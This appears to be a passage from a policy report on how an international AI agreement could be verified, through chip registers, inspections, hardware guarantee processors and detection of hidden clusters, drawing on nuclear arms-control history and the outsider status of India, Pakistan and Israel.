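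1. Each state declares its large data centres and lists the chips in them.
2. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.
3. Chipmakers report every new AI chip, and officials follow it from the factory to a declared site.
4. Inspectors check what work the chips are doing, and the operator switches off any chips they can't check.

The first two steps need no new technology. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

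In the third step, a chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only the holder of the chip's secret key can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than a million dollars over several years. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that if someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

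The fourth step is the hardest, because a camera can't show whether a chip is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. One solution is for the operator to log every job and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, which would expose any later change. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the jobs and compare the results. They need to rerun only a tiny part of the work. If a forbidden run took 1 per cent of the chips' time and inspectors sampled 300 moments, the chance of hitting the run at least once would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

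The reruns need a computer that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing might host it, which would be a rare technical role for a middle power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking traffic on the link between the data centre and the outside world, which avoids part of the problem. Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could still answer text queries but could not efficiently train a large model together.

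### Chips that report on themselves

Resident inspectors are expensive and may see secrets, so some researchers want to build the reporting into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which handles all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could count the chip's operations and sign the total with a secret key. Many such devices could combine their counts into a single claim, for instance that training a model took fewer operations than the limit, without revealing anything else about it. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the key and could also destroy the chip.

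The same device could enforce rules. It might block large training runs that lacked a licence, or stop the chip if its owner missed a software update due every three months. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could set the rules. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a related design that would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip, so that an attacker had to defeat all of them without breaking the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

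Governments that complained about an American "kill switch" in June 2026 may not want one inside every chip. Shared control would reassure some of them, but it becomes harder to arrange as more governments take part. If ten governments all had to approve each large training run, any one of them could block the others' runs, and under majority rule six could block the runs of the other four.

The table gives Ansari's ratings for the main methods.

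| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Chip register and timed location checks | Whether chips have moved | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Rerunning sampled jobs | Whether the operator's log is true | Needs research |
| Guarantee processors and other counters in chips | How much computation a chip has done | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread |
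| Large runs that need several governments' digital signatures | Whether all of them agreed | No prototype |

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that serious effort could make data-centre checks possible within a few years. If governments accepted intrusive inspections, they could therefore start now and relax the inspections later.

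American export officials could try some of these methods first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking buyers to return particular chips at short notice. A company that had secretly resold those chips could not return them.

These methods check how much computing power a developer uses. An agreement that limited what a model can do would also need reliable tests for dangerous abilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

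### Hidden clusters

Inspectors at declared sites can't see what a government leaves out of its declaration. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Cooling equipment reveals large clusters. About 10,000 H100s need cooling towers or water-cooled equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A thousand can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say a determined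 government might hide even a larger cluster.

The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed two proposed limits on a training run, if each chip sustained 3 × 10^14 operations per second. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above the lower limit, and two other proposals use the higher one. Scher and colleagues assume faster chips, which would cut these times by roughly two-thirds.

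| Hidden H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 9 hours | 13 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 4 days | 11 years |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary building | 6 weeks | a century |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 13 months | 1,000 years |

A government could break the lower limit in six weeks with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. Breaking the higher limit within a year or so would require one of the largest and most conspicuous data centres in the world. A lower limit may be safer if everyone keeps it, but it is much harder to verify.

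Cheating gets easier over time. If better methods keep halving the computation needed every eight months, then in a little over two years 1,000 chips could do what 10,000 do now. A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

The spread of national data centres affects the search for hidden chips more than it affects other parts of verification. India's 38,000 processors or the Gulf's large chip allowances would be easy to find, but every country with its own chips is another place where a few hundred could go missing. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier by leaving fewer governments with large amounts of computing power. Sovereign AI programmes make it harder by increasing that number.

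### Weapons that look the same after an update

Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but only the SS-20 was illegal under the 1987 treaty. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told the two apart by detecting neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI.

A drone's autonomy depends on its software, which can't be seen from the outside. An engineer could reprogram a Ukrainian drone with the TFL-1 module to choose its own target without changing the airframe, camera or computer. An inspector who approved the drone in the morning couldn't tell what it would do that evening, because soldiers could load the new program in minutes and delete it before the next visit. Limits on computing power wouldn't help either, since 16 processors can train a detection model in six hours.

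Petrie and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a guarantee processor in a drone could prove what restrictions its software contains. But an army could replace the processor with an ordinary chip when war broke out, which they consider a very difficult problem. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes third-party inspections to find out whether a system such as a military drone contains any AI. These might work for a complete ban on AI in some type of weapon, because an inspector could look for the necessary processor. They would work much less well for the rules most governments want, which allow AI but require human control.

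Governments also have good reason to keep inspectors away from the software, because anyone who can examine a drone's detection model can work out which nets or paint will fool it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects detailed rules on AI in weapons to face severe political challenges.

Large military models are a better prospect for verification. If an army trained a campaign-planning model in a data centre with guarantee processors, it could prove which training methods it had or had not used without handing over the model. This could cover the strategic systems that most worry Fujimoto and Benz.

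In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That year they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests, which were difficult to detect. Governments could similarly inspect large AI training runs and rely on good faith for rules on drones.

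### Pairs of states and a common inspectorate

If states inspect one another directly, every pair has to agree on terms. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives the earlier figure of 45 for ten states. Eleven middle powers plus the United States and China would form 78 pairs, and they would need 156 inspection arrangements because each member of a pair would inspect the other.

A common inspectorate needs only one agreement with each state.

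| States | Pairs to satisfy | Agreements with a common inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 13 | 78 | 13 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

Past treaties follow this pattern to some extent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate.

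The inspectorate doesn't remove the distrust between particular rivals. India would care much more about checks on Pakistan and China than about checks between the dozens of other pairs of countries. It would want to know whether the inspectors could resist Chinese pressure and whether Pakistani staff would see Indian sites. A neutral body's main advantage is that governments find its reports harder to dismiss as hostile propaganda.

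Backing from a great power can also shield a state from inspection. Many treaties let a member demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspected site, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states don't make these demands when a great power backs the suspected state, as China backs Pakistan and the United States backs Israel. The researchers suggest automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern of electricity use or chip purchases would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

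The difficulty of verification may depend more on the number of sites than on the number of states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of more than 10 megawatts worldwide, including many that don't run AI. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's could probably cover those. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of more than 100 kilowatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. A treaty that covered them all would need a far larger staff, even if only two countries joined.

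Staff would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### The November 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines the two systems. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence agencies to check everyone. A common technical body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections for all members, and would pass everything it learned to both countries. The two countries would form the executive council, which would act only by consensus. The council could admit other powerful states later, but it could also amend the agreement without the consent of members not on the council.

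The obligations on a country such as India would be heavy:

- **Chips.** India would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a declared site. It would update the register every 90 days and ask permission before moving chips.
- **Training.** Runs above the reporting threshold would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the building, and could use only methods on an approved list.
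- **Inspections.** India would have 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, and might face up to 20 a year.
- **Research.** India would ban work on much more efficient training methods and on better AI chips, and American and Chinese officials could interview its researchers.

In return, members could keep using existing models and buy chips for approved purposes, and would gain some assurance that nobody else was building superintelligence. Checks at sensitive military sites would be less intrusive, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair.

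Any Indian government would find it very hard to accept a Chinese official having a veto over training runs in Bengaluru. Giving India a seat on the council might help, but every new seat adds a veto. Challenge inspections also need consensus, so the United States could already block one in Israel and China could block one in Pakistan. If India and Pakistan joined the council, each could block inspections of its own sites.

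Members would normally deny AI chips and the machines that make them to states that refuse to join, and could also stop renting them computing power. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would first have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

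Threats of force would be least credible against India, Pakistan and Israel, since all three have nuclear weapons. Denying them chips would be a more realistic penalty. It would hurt India and Israel, which depend on American processors, but would do little to stop any of the three from building AI for drones.

### Three states outside the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. It allows five of them to have nuclear weapons, while the rest promise not to build any and accept IAEA inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed that it has them. The treaty has still lasted for decades, which shows that a regime can survive when some capable states stay outside it.

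The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged many countries.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. In 1992 its members began to require that most customers accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities. India's test therefore led to stricter controls, which the suppliers could adopt without India's signature.

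In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. It could then buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons. Critics said the exemption rewarded India for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan wanted the same terms and did not get them, but China kept building reactors there and said older agreements allowed it.

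Pakistan, which was outside the treaty, did more damage as a supplier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, brought home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, helping them start or speed up their own programmes, until investigators exposed the network in 2003 and 2004.

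In 1988 India and Pakistan also agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even after wars and crises. Nobody inspects the sites, and each government decides what to list. The agreement has clear limits, since India may have hit Kirana Hills in 2025, but it has survived more than thirty years without either country joining the larger treaty. The two countries could add a similar yearly notice about the AI systems that feed into their nuclear warnings, or a promise not to attack those systems with cyber weapons.

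India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared its stockpile and let international inspectors watch its destruction, which finished in 2009. Pakistan also joined, while Israel signed but never ratified the convention. The convention has the same rules for everyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India rejected, gives five states a special status. An AI agreement run by Washington and Beijing would look to India much more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

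### What carries over to AI

Supplier controls extend well to agreements with more parties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI rules could import advanced chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A chip suppliers' group could therefore be smaller than the nuclear one and could start without India or Pakistan.

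Software is different because anyone who has it can copy it. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so a country that wants a second bomb needs another 25 kilograms, which inspectors can weigh. The weights of a very large model such as Kimi K3 take up about 2,800 gigabytes, which a fast connection can copy in under 40 minutes.

Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network, but it was still far from a working weapon when it gave up its program in 2003. By contrast, someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough processors to run it. The nuclear regime could tolerate three outsiders partly because their weapons stayed in their own countries. If an outsider or a careless member published the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors could not retrieve the copies.

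How much it matters that a state stays outside an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by an outsider as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model, since four nuclear-armed states are now outside it. A state's absence would matter less for an agreement on reporting incidents or testing models, because one state's refusal leaves the others no worse off than before.

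AI violations could also leave less warning time. Building a bomb usually takes years and large industrial sites, whereas a secret cluster could break the draft's training limit in days or weeks. In the repeated game described earlier, a government that expects to detect cheating within three years might comply with a limit, but detection that slow would be of little use if the cheat could finish a dangerous model in six weeks.

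States outside an AI agreement would be most dangerous if they could get chips from a supplier that ignored the rules. Pakistan is the obvious case, because China agreed to build more reactors there after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A chip agreement would depend on China refusing to sell chips to Pakistan.
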